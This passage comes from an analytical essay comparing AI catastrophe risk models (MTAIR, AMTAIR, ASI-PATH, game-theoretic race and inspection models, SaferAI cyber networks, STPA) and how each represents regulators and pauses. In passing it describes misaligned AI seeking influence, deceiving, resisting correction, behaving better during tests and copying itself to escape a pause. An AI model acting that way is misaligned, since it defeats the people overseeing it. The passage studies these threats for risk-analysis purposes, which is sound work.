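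The MTAIR members say much more about how a project could outgrow the rest of the world. They use half of world economic output as an upper limit on the lead a project would need, then compare the time it would take to reach that share with its head start over competitors. For example, a project with 1% of world output produces 1/99 as much as everyone else combined. If that ratio doubled every month, the project would reach half of world output in about 6.6 months, so a seven-month head start would be enough.

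The MTAIR members do not describe comparable inputs for governing systems. Seven months is a short time to pass a law, but the description includes no arrow from the speed of growth to the chance that governments intervene. The members also point out that a project might need far less than half the economy, because people have seized power by manipulation. They cite Hitler, who took control of Germany mostly by manipulating its political system. They count manipulation when estimating a project's potential to gain an advantage, but it is just as much a reason to expect governing systems to fail.

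Even a project that could gain a decisive advantage might not try to. The map therefore separates ability from choice:

$$P(\text{advantage})=P(\text{able})\,P(\text{pursues}\mid\text{able})$$

The project pursues the advantage if its AI seeks influence, or if the AI does what the project's members want and they direct it to do so. The result is catastrophic if the AI is misaligned or if the people in charge have sufficiently bad aims. This part of the map includes human intentions, but it treats them as a trait of the people on the project. A laboratory director who would prefer that nobody dominate the world might still try to dominate it if she expected a rival to do so first. The map does not include the rival's behaviour among the inputs to this choice.

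In another set of paths, humans lose control even though no project gains a decisive advantage. Two of the three scenarios require society to have become dependent on AI, because otherwise people might be able to switch it off or recover after a collapse. The inputs to dependence are the incentive to take humans out of decisions and the speed of economic growth. In the third scenario, the AI systems do what their users want, but competition between the users destroys most of what people value. The map therefore treats competition as a cause of catastrophe, but doesn't include it among the inputs to correction.

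| Part of the map | What feeds into it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting course | Whether the AI accepts correction, deceives or seeks influence; speed of progress; AI help with safety | Legal authority, developers' incentives, who receives the evidence, rivalry |
| Governing systems | No inputs described | All four |
| Choice to pursue an advantage | The AI's influence-seeking; the aims of the project's members | Authority over the project, penalties, what it knows about its rivals, rivalry |
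| Research finishing in time | Investment, chance, a recognised alarm | What makes funders respond, authority to delay development |
| Dependence on AI | Incentive to take humans out of decisions; speed of growth | Authority to keep humans involved, information about growing dependence |

The missing inputs matter most when one institution affects several nodes. A misaligned AI can gain a decisive advantage only if both correction and governing systems fail. Suppose each fails half the time. If they fail independently, both fail in 25% of cases. If both depend on the same government's competence and always fail together, both fail in 50% of cases. To represent this dependence, a quantitative version of the map would need a common parent for the two nodes, perhaps the government's competence.

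### Is any of it a decision node?

The guide MTAIR members wrote to their diagrams describes two main kinds of node. Variable nodes represent hypotheses, points of dispute and other quantities, while modules contain smaller networks. Small squares stand for AND, OR and NOT. The guide mentions no decision or utility nodes.

The software's vendor nevertheless calls the maps influence diagrams. In *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?*, Analytica's case study of the project, the vendor describes a green node labelled "Investment" as depicting the decision on what kind of research to fund. This node is the map's best candidate for a decision node, but the project's members describe investment only as something that affects how long research takes. They do not list the funder's options, specify what the funder would know when choosing, or score the results. A user could change the level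 of investment and see how the risk changes, but would have to choose the best level outside the model.

By Heckerman and Shachter's rule, a model that advises a research funder should treat everyone else's choices as chance variables, so the absence of decision nodes for governments and laboratories is not in itself a fault. The funder would still want these variables to have inputs, because it may be able to change some of those inputs.

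### Arrows that need not be causes

Adding inputs would not be enough to evaluate a policy, because an arrow in the map means only that information about one node changes the estimate for another. The members say that the map is not a causal model. Some arrows do represent causes, but only where the causal relationship helps estimate a probability.

In the MTAIR map, one of the arrows into influence-seeking runs from evidence to a conclusion. The project's members suggest looking at organisms, companies and states, which all seek influence to varying degrees. Someone who learned that nearly all of them do might raise their estimate that advanced AI will too, but no government could make AI safer by changing how companies or states behaved in the past. By contrast, the arrow from successful safety research to a corrigible system is naturally read as causal, and a funder could act on it by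 supporting that research.

A forecast can use both causal and non-causal arrows, so an arrow between a fuel gauge and the fuel level can point either way. But a funder who wants to know what stronger governing systems would achieve must decide whether each arrow on the path from that node to catastrophe would still hold after an intervention. The map does not mark which ones would. This limits its use for policy more than the lack of numbers does, because adding numbers to an arrow does not make it causal.

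### Limits the project admits

The MTAIR members consider the logic of their account of lost control more binary than is justified. In their account, for example, society either depends on AI or does not, whereas a real government might be able to switch off AI in schools but not in the electricity grid.

The MTAIR members also ignore the possibility of recovering from a temporary loss of control, which is part of the human response that Carlsmith's premise 5 covers. If people recovered from a third of such episodes, a model without recovery would overstate the number of resulting catastrophes by half. The members do not consider worlds with both aligned and misaligned systems either, although a government trying to regain control would probably want help from the aligned ones.

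The parts of the map about safety research are the least finished. The members found it hard to model agendas whose supporters had not explained how success would reduce the risk. Transparency research, which aims to show what an AI system is doing internally, was especially hard to place because it can help several other agendas, while the map mostly gives each agenda its own path. For a regulator, transparency might be the most useful agenda, since it could provide the evidence for a pause.

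### Building the networks automatically

In his master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) tries to do this kind of mapping with language models. He estimates that the MTAIR approach takes 200 to 400 hours of expert work per argument. His system, AMTAIR, is meant to turn a written argument into a Bayesian network in minutes.

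AMTAIR works in two stages. First, a language model reads the text and lists the variables and the arrows between them. The program then generates a question for every probability the network needs, and the language model answers from the text where it can. If the text gives no number, the model may translate a phrase such as "very likely" into one. Because the stages are separate, a person can check the arrows before any probabilities are added.

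Unlike MTAIR, AMTAIR treats every arrow as causal. Meyer needs this to evaluate policies, which he represents as interventions on the network, but it also makes the direction of each arrow more important. In his first attempt, about half of the nodes were subtly wrong, several arrows pointed backwards, and repeated runs produced different networks. He introduced the two stages in response.

His main test is Carlsmith's argument, which becomes a network of 23 nodes and 29 arrows. Carlsmith discussed deployment at length but never separated it from his premises. In the network, deployment has its own node with two states, "deploy" and "withhold". Its parents are the incentives to build advanced systems and whether the AI is deceptive.

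| Incentives to build | AI deceptive? | Probability of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Yes | 90% |
| Strong | No | 75% |
| Weak | Yes | 60% |
| Weak | No | 30% |

The deployment node is a chance node with inputs, although its states look like options. If the AI is equally likely to be deceptive or honest, whatever the incentives, setting the incentives to "weak" cuts the chance of deployment from 82.5% to 45%. Setting the deployment node itself to "withhold" represents a ban that everyone obeys.

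The node still leaves out much of what Carlsmith wrote about, such as retraining, liability and reputation. Incentives to build a system differ from incentives to release it, since a company might willingly build a system that it would fear being sued for releasing. The node also has no incoming arrow from a regulator's powers or from safety test results, so to study a licensing law, a user would first have to guess how much it weakens the incentives.

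None of the four percentages comes from Carlsmith's six credences. Meyer says that the language model used Carlsmith's estimates where they were available and inferred reasonable values elsewhere, so the table consists mostly of a language model's estimates of how laboratories behave. AMTAIR can also fill in a probability that an argument leaves unspecified by assuming maximum uncertainty, which is 50% for a yes-or-no variable. That could be far too high or far too low for a regulator's decision to pause, though Meyer calls the assumption conservative.

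Meyer describes the network as including "corrective mechanisms that might interrupt the chain". The network gives human disempowerment a probability of 100% once power-seeking reaches a sufficient scale, and 0% below that scale. These mechanisms, including any response to a warning, must therefore keep power-seeking from reaching that scale. This rule is close to Carlsmith's premise 5, but it means the disempowerment node contains no information about institutions.

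The numbers at the end of the chain are also inconsistent. In the network, disempowerment has a probability of 20.8% and leads to existential catastrophe 95% of the time. Those figures imply a catastrophe risk of about 20%, but the network's figure is 5%. The 20.8% is probably Carlsmith's running product after three premises, whereas disempowerment comes after five, when the product is 5.4%. The extraction seems to have attached a correct number to the wrong node.

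Meyer's small test network about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass contains a similar mistake. Rain has a probability of 20%, and the sprinkler runs 1% of the time when it rains and 40% of the time when it does not. The sprinkler should therefore be on 32.2% of the time (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.4). The thesis gives 44.8% for the sprinkler and 32.2% for wet grass, so it appears to have swapped the two overall probabilities. The 1% is also doubtful, because the source text says only that people "usually" leave the sprinkler off in the rain.

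These errors are easy to miss because every pair of probabilities still adds up to 100%. A program could catch them by recalculating each node from its parents, but Meyer leaves detecting such inconsistencies to future versions.

As a check on the extraction, Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer independently turned Carlsmith's paper and one other into networks by hand. Meyer reports that the structures converged but the probabilities varied. This is some evidence that the system finds the main variables and arrows in a text, but much weaker evidence for its probabilities, and evaluating a policy requires both. Two papers are also a small sample, and Meyer describes the validation as preliminary. For now, AMTAIR is more useful for identifying which human choices an argument depends on than for estimating how those choices will turn out.

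## Which AI risk models contain decision nodes?

Few models of AI catastrophe contain decision nodes. Carlsmith's tree and Meyer's network have none, and the MTAIR members describe none in their map. The main exception is ASI-PATH, a fault tree by Barrett and Baum that includes five interventions as decision nodes. Barrett and Baum describe no arrow leading into any of the five, so the model leaves out why anyone would choose an intervention.

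### Review boards in ASI-PATH

ASI-PATH concerns a "seed AI", a system that can improve itself repeatedly until it becomes superintelligent. In the model, catastrophe occurs only if six conditions hold: such self-improvement is possible, people build a seed AI, containment fails, human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail, the AI does not adopt safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

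The five interventions are review boards for risky research, support for safety research, enhancement of human abilities, confinement (restrictions built into the AI) and enforcement, in which some AI systems hold others back. Arrows run from each intervention to the failures it could make less likely. For example, enhanced humans might keep pace with an AI that improves slowly but not with one that improves suddenly, so the arrows from the enhancement node go only to the slow kinds of takeoff.

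A review board would judge how dangerous a project is and could recommend that the researchers stop or that funders withdraw. Barrett and Baum compare it to the US health department's review of biomedical research that could be misused, which helps determine whether the department funds a project and which safety procedures it must follow.

In the model, a separate arrow runs from the review-board node to each basic route to a seed AI, because a board may work better on some routes than others. A design based partly on the human brain might need a large, dedicated project that a board could easily find. An AI that emerged from many connected systems on the internet would be harder to stop, because the infrastructure is already in place.

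The separate arrows matter because the board's overall effect depends on how likely each route is. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these two routes independently has a 10% chance of producing a seed AI, and that a board cuts the chance for the brain-based route to 4% but for the internet route only to 9%. The chance of at least one seed AI falls from 19% to 12.6%, a cut of a third. Now suppose the internet route's chance rises to 30% and the brain-based route's falls to 2%. With the same proportional effects on each route, the board cuts the total from 31.4% to 27.6%, or by about an eighth. A modeller who had drawn a single arrow and recorded a cut of a third would greatly overestimate the board's effect in this second case.

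Another arrow runs from review boards to the possibility that developers build a superintelligence without any containment, because a board could require containment. But boards might also affect containment by causing delay. Barrett and Baum suggest that building a seed AI earlier could make takeoff slower and easier to contain, while leaving less time to design safe goals. A board that delayed research by ten years could therefore make unsafe goals less likely but failed containment more likely, and both are conditions for catastrophe. The tree has no variable for when the AI is built, so a user would have to estimate the two effects separately.

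The tree has three approaches to making an AI's goals safe, five ways for each approach to fail, and two periods, before and during takeoff, in which each failure could occur. Support for safety research could have a different effect in each of these 30 cases, so assessing that one intervention could require 30 estimates. Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities to any part of the model because they thought doing so rigorously would take much more research.

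Barrett and Baum mention several possible inputs when they discuss review boards. A board might misjudge a project, have no authority over research in other countries, or never learn of a secret project. A treaty could extend its reach. The model has no nodes for these factors, although Barrett and Baum say that the relationships they show are only illustrative. The model also leaves out what would lead a government to set up a board, such as an accident or public pressure, and what evidence the board would see when it judged a project.

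It is also unclear who makes these decisions. Barrett and Baum say that governments, companies, universities, funders, civil society and researchers could all carry out interventions, but one actor is unlikely to control all five interventions. If the model is for a government considering a review board, a laboratory's choice about confining its AI should be a chance node. The diagram has no single decision maker, no way of scoring outcomes and no probabilities, so nobody can solve it for the best choice. It can still help a funder see which parts of the problem an intervention would not address.

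In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) added numbers to ASI-PATH to model a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The two disagreed about whether humans could evaluate an AI's values, whether humans could create an AI with desirable values, and whether an AI could develop such values by itself. Baum and colleagues found that differences in expert judgement could greatly change the estimated risk.

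They then used the estimates to study how strongly to confine an AI. The best strength depended on the balance between the first two points of dispute. This is plausible, since confinement lets people examine an AI before it can do harm, which is useful only if they can tell what its values are. Confinement could also interfere with training, because Goertzel's preferred method relies on people interacting with the AI as it grows. Of the work on ASI-PATH, this analysis comes closest to solving a decision node, since it compares options by their effect on risk. But the decision is about how to build the AI, and the model still has no institution that responds to evidence.

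### Giving each party its own decisions

ASI-PATH cannot show two parties reacting to each other. For example, a review board might become stricter if laboratories hid their projects, and the laboratories might hide more in response. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended influence diagrams to cover such cases in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2003). In their diagrams, every decision node and utility node belongs to a particular player.

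A single best policy no longer exists, because what is best for one player depends on what the others do. The solution is instead a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player would gain by changing only its own. If $\sigma_i^*$ is player i's policy in the equilibrium and $\sigma_{-i}^*$ stands for everyone else's, then for every alternative policy $\sigma_i$,

$$EU_i(\sigma_i^*,\sigma_{-i}^*)\ \ge\ EU_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i}^*)$$

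In a simple inspection game, a developer can save an amount g by cutting corners on safety, but it pays a fine F if the regulator inspects. An inspection costs the regulator k and prevents the harm h that cutting corners would otherwise cause. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice. If the developer were certain not to cut corners, the regulator wouldn't inspect, and then the developer would cut corners after all. Certain inspection would deter the developer, but the regulator would then be spending k to prevent harm that wouldn't have occurred.

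When the fine is larger than the saving and the harm is larger than the cost of inspecting, the only equilibrium has both of them acting unpredictably. The regulator inspects with a probability q that leaves the developer indifferent, and the developer cuts corners with a probability p that leaves the regulator indifferent:

$$q=\frac{g}{F},\qquad p=\frac{k}{h}$$

Suppose cutting corners saves $10 million, the fine is $50 million, an inspection costs $1 million and the harm is $20 million. The regulator then inspects 20% of the time and the developer cuts corners 5% of the time. If the fine doubles, the regulator relies on the larger fine and inspects only 10% of the time, so the developer still cuts corners 5% of the time. If the cost of an inspection halves instead, the developer cuts corners 2.5% of the time.

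If a model instead fixed the inspection rate at 20%, doubling the fine would make cutting corners unprofitable on average, and the developer would stop altogether. Whether the larger fine appears to work therefore depends on whether the model treats the regulator as a player or as a fixed inspection rate. The equilibrium is not necessarily the better forecast, though, because real regulators may follow an inspection schedule or have a budget they must spend.

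Koller and Milch also showed how to avoid solving every decision at once. Suppose a developer sees its own test results and decides whether to release a system, and a regulator then decides whether to order a pause. If the regulator also sees the test results, it can choose well without knowing how the developer made its decision, so the analyst can solve the regulator's decision first and then the developer's. If the regulator sees only that the developer released the system, it has to work out what the release implies about the test results, which depends on the developer's policy. The developer's best policy also depends on how the regulator will react, so the analyst must solve both decisions together.

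Theorists have modeled AI development as games, usually without drawing them as influence diagrams. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability equal to the winner's s. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

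If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead. Suppose the leader is ahead of its closest rival by Δ and chooses safety s. The rival could win by reducing its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would give it an expected value of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. The leader is therefore safe from being overtaken in this way only if

$$s-\Delta\le(1-e)s,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s\le\frac{\Delta}{e}$$

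With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. None of the teams wants a disaster, and greater enmity doesn't make them value one more highly.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding teams and giving them information about capabilities can also increase the danger. Free information never harms a single decision maker, but it can in a race, because rivals react to it. A team that knows it is only slightly ahead has a reason to take more risk. Someone who used a model with only one decision maker to assess a proposal that laboratories publish their capabilities would miss this effect.

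Unlike the race model, *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) includes regulators alongside users and developers. Users decide whether to trust AI systems, developers decide whether to make them trustworthy, and regulators decide whether to do their job properly, which is costly. Strategies with higher payoffs spread as if players copied their more successful peers rather than calculating an equilibrium.

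In this model, regulators need an incentive to regulate effectively. Governments can reward those that do, which produces some trustworthy development if the AI is not too risky for users. Alternatively, users can trust AI only when its regulators are effective, which works if regulation doesn't cost too much. Effective regulation is thus a result of the model rather than an assumption. Neither this game nor the race includes a regulator who can respond to a warning shot with a pause, so both are better suited to comparing incentives than to estimating the chance that a problem is corrected.

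### Safeguards inside the model, the pause outside it

The quantitative models from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern misuse, especially cyber attacks, for which there is more data than for loss of control. They are Bayesian networks or similar models, and they represent human behaviour as uncertain quantities.

The non-profit organisation SaferAI has produced the most detailed examples. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the method. For each type of attack, they estimate the number of attackers N, the number of attempts A that each one makes per year, the probability $p_i$ of success at each necessary step, and the harm H from a successful attack. In simplified form,

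$$\text{expected annual harm}=N\times A\times\prod_i p_i\times H$$

If 50 groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $500,000, the expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI lets each group attempt 30 attacks a year and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $22.5 million. The real models use ranges for these quantities and sample from them many times.

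*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For one of these risk models, nine cybersecurity experts estimated what each quantity would be if an AI system could solve problems up to a given level of difficulty on a standard test. Language models simulating experts supplied estimates on a larger scale. In seven of the nine risk models, the AI systems available at the time of the experiments increased the risk above a baseline without useful AI. The increase came from more attackers, more attempts, higher success rates and greater damage, in proportions that varied between models.

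These models represent an attacker's choices in two ways. Some choices are included in the counts, so a person who decides to become a ransomware criminal because AI has made it easy adds one to N. Others appear at what the modellers call a CHOICE gate, where an attacker can use only one of several methods. For example, a thief might smuggle data out through disguised internet traffic or through an insider with a USB stick, but trying one rules out the other. Neither the counts nor the gates are decision nodes, because the modellers do not score the attacker's options or solve for the best one.

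The number of attackers should also depend on the chance of success, since a crime that works more often attracts more criminals. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and say their method does not yet measure it. If the success rate doubled and this drew in 50% more attackers, the harm would triple. Experts may allow for some of this effect when they estimate how AI affects the number of attackers, but an analyst who changes only the success rate, for example to test a new defence, will miss the resulting change in the number of attackers.

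The model does not represent defenders' decisions either. The type of target determines the level of defence, and experts take existing defences into account when they estimate the probability of each step. Better login security at a hospital would appear in the model as a lower probability that attackers get in. This is enough to compare defences, one of the model's intended uses, but the model cannot predict whether hospitals will buy better security in response to a wave of attacks.

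In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues leave out the developer's safeguards more completely. They assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous capabilities, either by getting around the safeguards or by modifying a system whose weights are public. The result is therefore the same whether the developer releases the system to everyone, restricts it to vetted customers or keeps it private. This assumption is reasonable for a cautious upper estimate, but a developer would have to estimate separately how much a restricted release would help.

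*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) represents safeguards more clearly. It proposes a Bayesian network for judging whether AI has pushed a cyber risk past a threshold, and uses phishing as an example. One node, with four states, represents the growth in phishing caused by AI. Its probabilities could depend on the availability of AI tools for attackers and on how well current methods detect phishing. Other nodes could represent how convincing the messages are and how well countermeasures work. Evidence for these nodes might come from experiments such as one in which a fully automated system got 54% of its targets to click on a link, about the same as human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing.

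The network's final node might have the states "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable". A user could vary the inputs to find out which defence would do most to keep the risk from becoming intolerable. The network does not model what happens if the risk reaches that state. Jackson and colleagues want developers, independent evaluators and oversight bodies to agree on decision points for halting development, restricting deployment or investing in protection. The network would inform these decisions but does not forecast them.

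SaferAI's models also estimate risk without representing the decision that follows. They are meant to support claims such as "if a system scores above this level, we are 90% confident that the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion", which a developer or regulator can then compare with a limit. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which regulators require developers to model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits fixed in advance before certifying a system for deployment. The paper leaves the design of the institutions and the level of the limits to policymakers.

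A city or an insurer preparing for attacks needs to forecast whether a regulator will certify a system, but the regulator making that decision does not. Suppose a model estimates that releasing a system would add $2 billion a year in damage, twice the legal limit. If the regulator always enforces the limit, the system adds no damage. If there is a 30% chance that the regulator gives in to pressure and allows the release, the expected added damage is $600 million a year. To calculate this, the insurer has to add a chance node for the regulator's decision, because the networks for cyber risk do not include one. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures yet.

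Adding the regulator would also create a loop, which a Bayesian network cannot contain. High risk leads to restrictions, restrictions lower the risk, and lower risk may lead the regulator to relax them. Defenders create the same problem in the phishing example, because better detection could reduce phishing and more phishing could lead companies to buy better detection. The modeller can copy the variables for each period, so that phishing this year affects detection next year, but every copy needs its own probabilities. Murray and colleagues instead use a static network, which they consider suitable for a one-year horizon and scarce data.

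### Institutions as controllers

Safety engineers represent loops in another way. In STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident happens because a system of controls fails to keep something within safe limits. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the associated method for finding how that could happen. Both treat an organisation as a controller, like a thermostat, with a goal, a model of what it controls, feedback that updates the model, and actions it can take.

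These parts correspond closely to those of a decision node, as the example of a regulator that can order a pause shows.

| Part of the control loop | For the regulator | Closest match in an influence diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Safety constraint | No system may run with a known serious fault | Utility node |
| Process model | What the regulator believes about the system | Probabilities given what the chooser knows |
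| Feedback | Test results and incident reports | Arrows into the decision node |
| Control actions | Order, extend or lift a pause | Options |
| Control algorithm | How the regulator gets from its beliefs to an order | Policy |

The last row shows the main difference. An analyst using STPA describes the policy the organisation has, or plans to have, and looks for ways it could go wrong, instead of calculating the best policy.

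*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them, then draws the controllers and the connections between them. The analyst then asks how each control action could be unsafe. A controller can fail to act when it should, act when it should not, act at the wrong time, or keep an action going for the wrong length of time. Finally, the analyst looks for the causes of each unsafe action.

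A regulator deciding whether to pause an AI system could make any of the four mistakes. It might never order a pause, might pause a safe system that hospitals rely on, might act only after the system had copied itself elsewhere, or might lift the pause before the developer had fixed the fault. In a model with a yes-or-no node for "the regulator pauses the system", the last two would count as successes. Barrett and colleagues expect mistakes of timing and duration to be especially hard to avoid with AI, because humans and AI systems work at different speeds.

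The causes can lie anywhere in the loop. The regulator might misunderstand the system because the system behaves better during tests or because the developer's reports arrive months late. It might understand the system but have a bad rule for acting on that knowledge, or give the right order to a developer that doesn't obey. A loss can also occur when every part works as designed. If a regulator reviews a system every six months, as the law requires, and the developer updates it weekly, as customers expect, the regulator may always be judging a version that is no longer in use.

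Control loops can also be stacked. A company controls its AI system, a regulator controls the company, and a legislature controls the regulator. Barrett and colleagues include these layers in their general scheme, but their detailed analysis covers only a human controller and a process that contains an AI. They treat the regulator only as a source of the limits that the human controller is supposed to enforce. They note that those limits might be missing because AI development outpaces regulation, official guidance is too vague to apply, governments disagree about acceptable risk, or nobody feels responsible for setting a limit.

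The MTAIR map lacks these kinds of input for its governing systems. But STPA doesn't assign probabilities, so it cannot show whether vague guidance is more dangerous than late reports, or whether either matters much compared with a technical failure. Barrett and colleagues also say that their framework is not meant to settle whether anyone should train or deploy more capable systems, and that no method of this kind is guaranteed to find every hazard.

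The results can still improve a model that does use probabilities. Touzet and colleagues list STPA as a tool for building scenarios and recommend that modellers build scenarios in a form they can later quantify. A modeller could replace the regulator's yes-or-no node with one that has four states: a pause in time, a pause that comes too late, a pause that ends too early, and no pause. Its parents could be the accuracy of the test results, the delay in reporting, and whether the developer obeys. If each parent had two states, the node would need eight rows of probabilities, and the modeller would have to find those probabilities elsewhere.

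## What is gained by giving an institution its own inputs?

A chance node with inputs takes more work than a fixed response probability. The example below shows the benefit of that extra work. Its figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates of any real risk.

In this example, an AI system already in use has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A warning appears in 60% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones. A dangerous system causes a catastrophe 50% of the time if nobody pauses it and 15% of the time if somebody does. Safe systems never cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe is a loss of 100 units, and a pause is a loss of 5 whether or not the system is dangerous.

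### One regulator, encoded four ways

If nobody ever responds, the risk is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%.

Now add a regulator that acts on 30% of the warnings it receives and never pauses a system without one. Warnings appear in 20% of all cases (12% with a dangerous system and 8% with a safe one), so the regulator pauses 6% of all systems. A modeller who wants a fixed response probability might look at that record and enter 6%. The model then spreads the pauses evenly over dangerous and safe systems, and the risk barely falls:

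$$0.2\times(0.06\times0.15+0.94\times0.5)\approx9.6\%$$

If the regulator's decision is a chance node with the warning as its parent, the regulator pauses only systems that produce a warning. A dangerous system produces a warning 60% of the time and the regulator acts on 30% of warnings, so it pauses 18% of dangerous systems. The risk is 8.7%, with the same number of pauses as before.

A decision node replaces the regulator's record with the best policy. After a warning, the system has a 0.12/0.20, or 60%, chance of being dangerous. The expected loss is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30 units if the regulator lets it run and 5 + 0.6 × 0.15 × 100 = 14 if the regulator pauses it. Without a warning, the chance of danger is only 10%, and the expected loss is 5 units for letting the system run and 6.5 for pausing it. The best policy is therefore to pause after every warning and at no other time, which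 reduces the risk to 5.8%.

Suppose engineers then improve the tests so that a warning appears in 90% of dangerous cases, with no more false alarms than before.

| Encoding | Risk with 60% detection | Risk with 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 10% | 10% |
| Fixed 6% chance of a pause | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Chance node: pauses after 30% of warnings | 8.7% | 8.1% |
| Decision node: best policy | 5.8% | 3.7% |

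The same improvement in testing is worth nothing, 0.6 percentage points or 2.1 points, depending on how the modeller represents the regulator.

The fixed number does badly here partly because 6% is the wrong number. A probability tree needs the chance of a pause given that the system is dangerous, which is 18%. Entering 18% gives 8.7%, the same answer as the chance node. But 18% is the product of two inputs, 60% and 30%. Once detection improves, it should be 27%, and the modeller has to change it by hand. A modeller who does this is already using the two inputs and might as well put them in the model, where other people can see them.

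### Which changes help, and which help each other

Write d for the share of dangerous systems that produce a warning and r for the share of warnings the regulator acts on. For the chance node, the whole example reduces to

$$\text{risk}=0.10-0.07\,d\,r$$

where 0.07 is the 20% chance of danger multiplied by the 35-point reduction that a pause brings.

The formula contains two inputs that somebody could try to change. Raising d from 60% to 90% lowers the risk from 8.7% to 8.1%. Doubling r from 30% to 60%, perhaps by giving the regulator emergency powers, lowers it to 7.5%. Doing both lowers it to 6.2%. This reduction of 2.5 points is larger than the 1.9 points from adding the separate reductions, because the additional warnings go to a regulator that is twice as likely to act on them.

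Because d and r are multiplied, raising one has little effect while the other is low. A regulator that ignores every warning gets no benefit from better tests. A funder that assessed the benefits of testing and legal reform separately, then added them up, would undervalue a programme that paid for both.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement between risk models on the order of interventions may matter more for decisions than agreement on the size of the risk. Two models might disagree widely about annual damage and still both rank one safeguard above another. The encodings of this regulator disagree on the order. With the chance node, doubling the response rate does twice as much good as improving detection. With the decision node, the regulator already responds to every warning, so only improving detection helps. With the fixed 6%, neither intervention has any effect.

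Separating the warning from the response also shows that comparing paused systems with unpaused ones can mislead. If the regulator that acts on 30% of warnings oversaw many such systems, 60% of the systems it paused would be dangerous and 9% would cause a catastrophe. Of the systems it left alone, 8.7% would cause one. Someone comparing the two groups would conclude that pauses are useless or slightly harmful, even though pausing a dangerous system cuts its risk by more than two thirds. If a government paused every system, the overall risk would be 3%.

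### Finding out what people disagree about

Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, both think a regulator would pause 18% of dangerous systems. They would agree completely in a probability tree, but they reach that figure differently. Ana believes tests catch 60% of dangerous systems and the regulator acts on 30% of warnings, while Ben believes tests catch only 20% and the regulator acts on 90%.

| Change | Risk according to Ana | Risk according to Ben |
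|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| The regulator acts on every warning | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Tests catch every dangerous system | 7.9% | 3.7% |

Ana and Ben agree on the total but disagree about nearly everything a funder would want to know. Ana should campaign for a stronger regulator, while Ben should pay for research on testing.

Separating the two quantities also makes it clearer what evidence would help. Engineers could plant faults in AI systems and count how many the tests find, which bears on d. Historians could count how often regulators in other industries acted on warnings of similar strength, which bears on r. Neither count bears directly on a question as broad as Carlsmith's premise 5.

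*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a case outside AI where a model seems to have helped. Oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen, marine biologists and government agencies disagreed for decades about what to do with the old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. A project called Rigs-to-Reefs built a model of the options, and the discussion turned to specific assumptions and objectives. Of the 22 organisations involved, 20 came to support the same plan, and the state legislature passed it into law almost unanimously.

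This is encouraging, but the account comes from people who advocate this kind of modelling and say they saw the process first-hand. Nobody knows whether the parties would have settled without a model. The AI dispute is probably harder to settle. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* observes that two AI experts may put the same event at 15% and 80%, which would be unusual for two meteorologists forecasting rain. If Ana and Ben discovered that they disagree about r, they would at least stop arguing about the total, but they might still have no record of AI regulators long enough to settle r.

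### What a warning is worth

The decision node also lets the modeller measure the value of information, a concept Ronald Howard defined in 1966, before he helped invent influence diagrams. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls an observation "material" if deleting the arrow from it to the decision makes the best achievable result worse. To value something the chooser cannot yet see, the modeller first adds an arrow from it to the decision, then applies the same test.

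Deleting the arrow from the warning to the regulator's decision leaves a regulator that knows only that 20% of systems are dangerous.

| What the regulator knows | Chance of danger | Expected cost of letting the system run | Expected cost of pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| There was a warning | 60% | 30 | 14 |
| There was no warning | 10% | 5 | 6.5 |
| Nothing about this system | 20% | 10 | 8 |

Without warnings, the best it can do is to pause every system, at an expected cost of 8 units. With them, it pays 14 units in the 20% of cases that produce a warning and 5 in the rest, or 6.8 on average. The value of the warning is the difference:

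$$8-(0.2\times14+0.8\times5)=8-6.8=1.2$$

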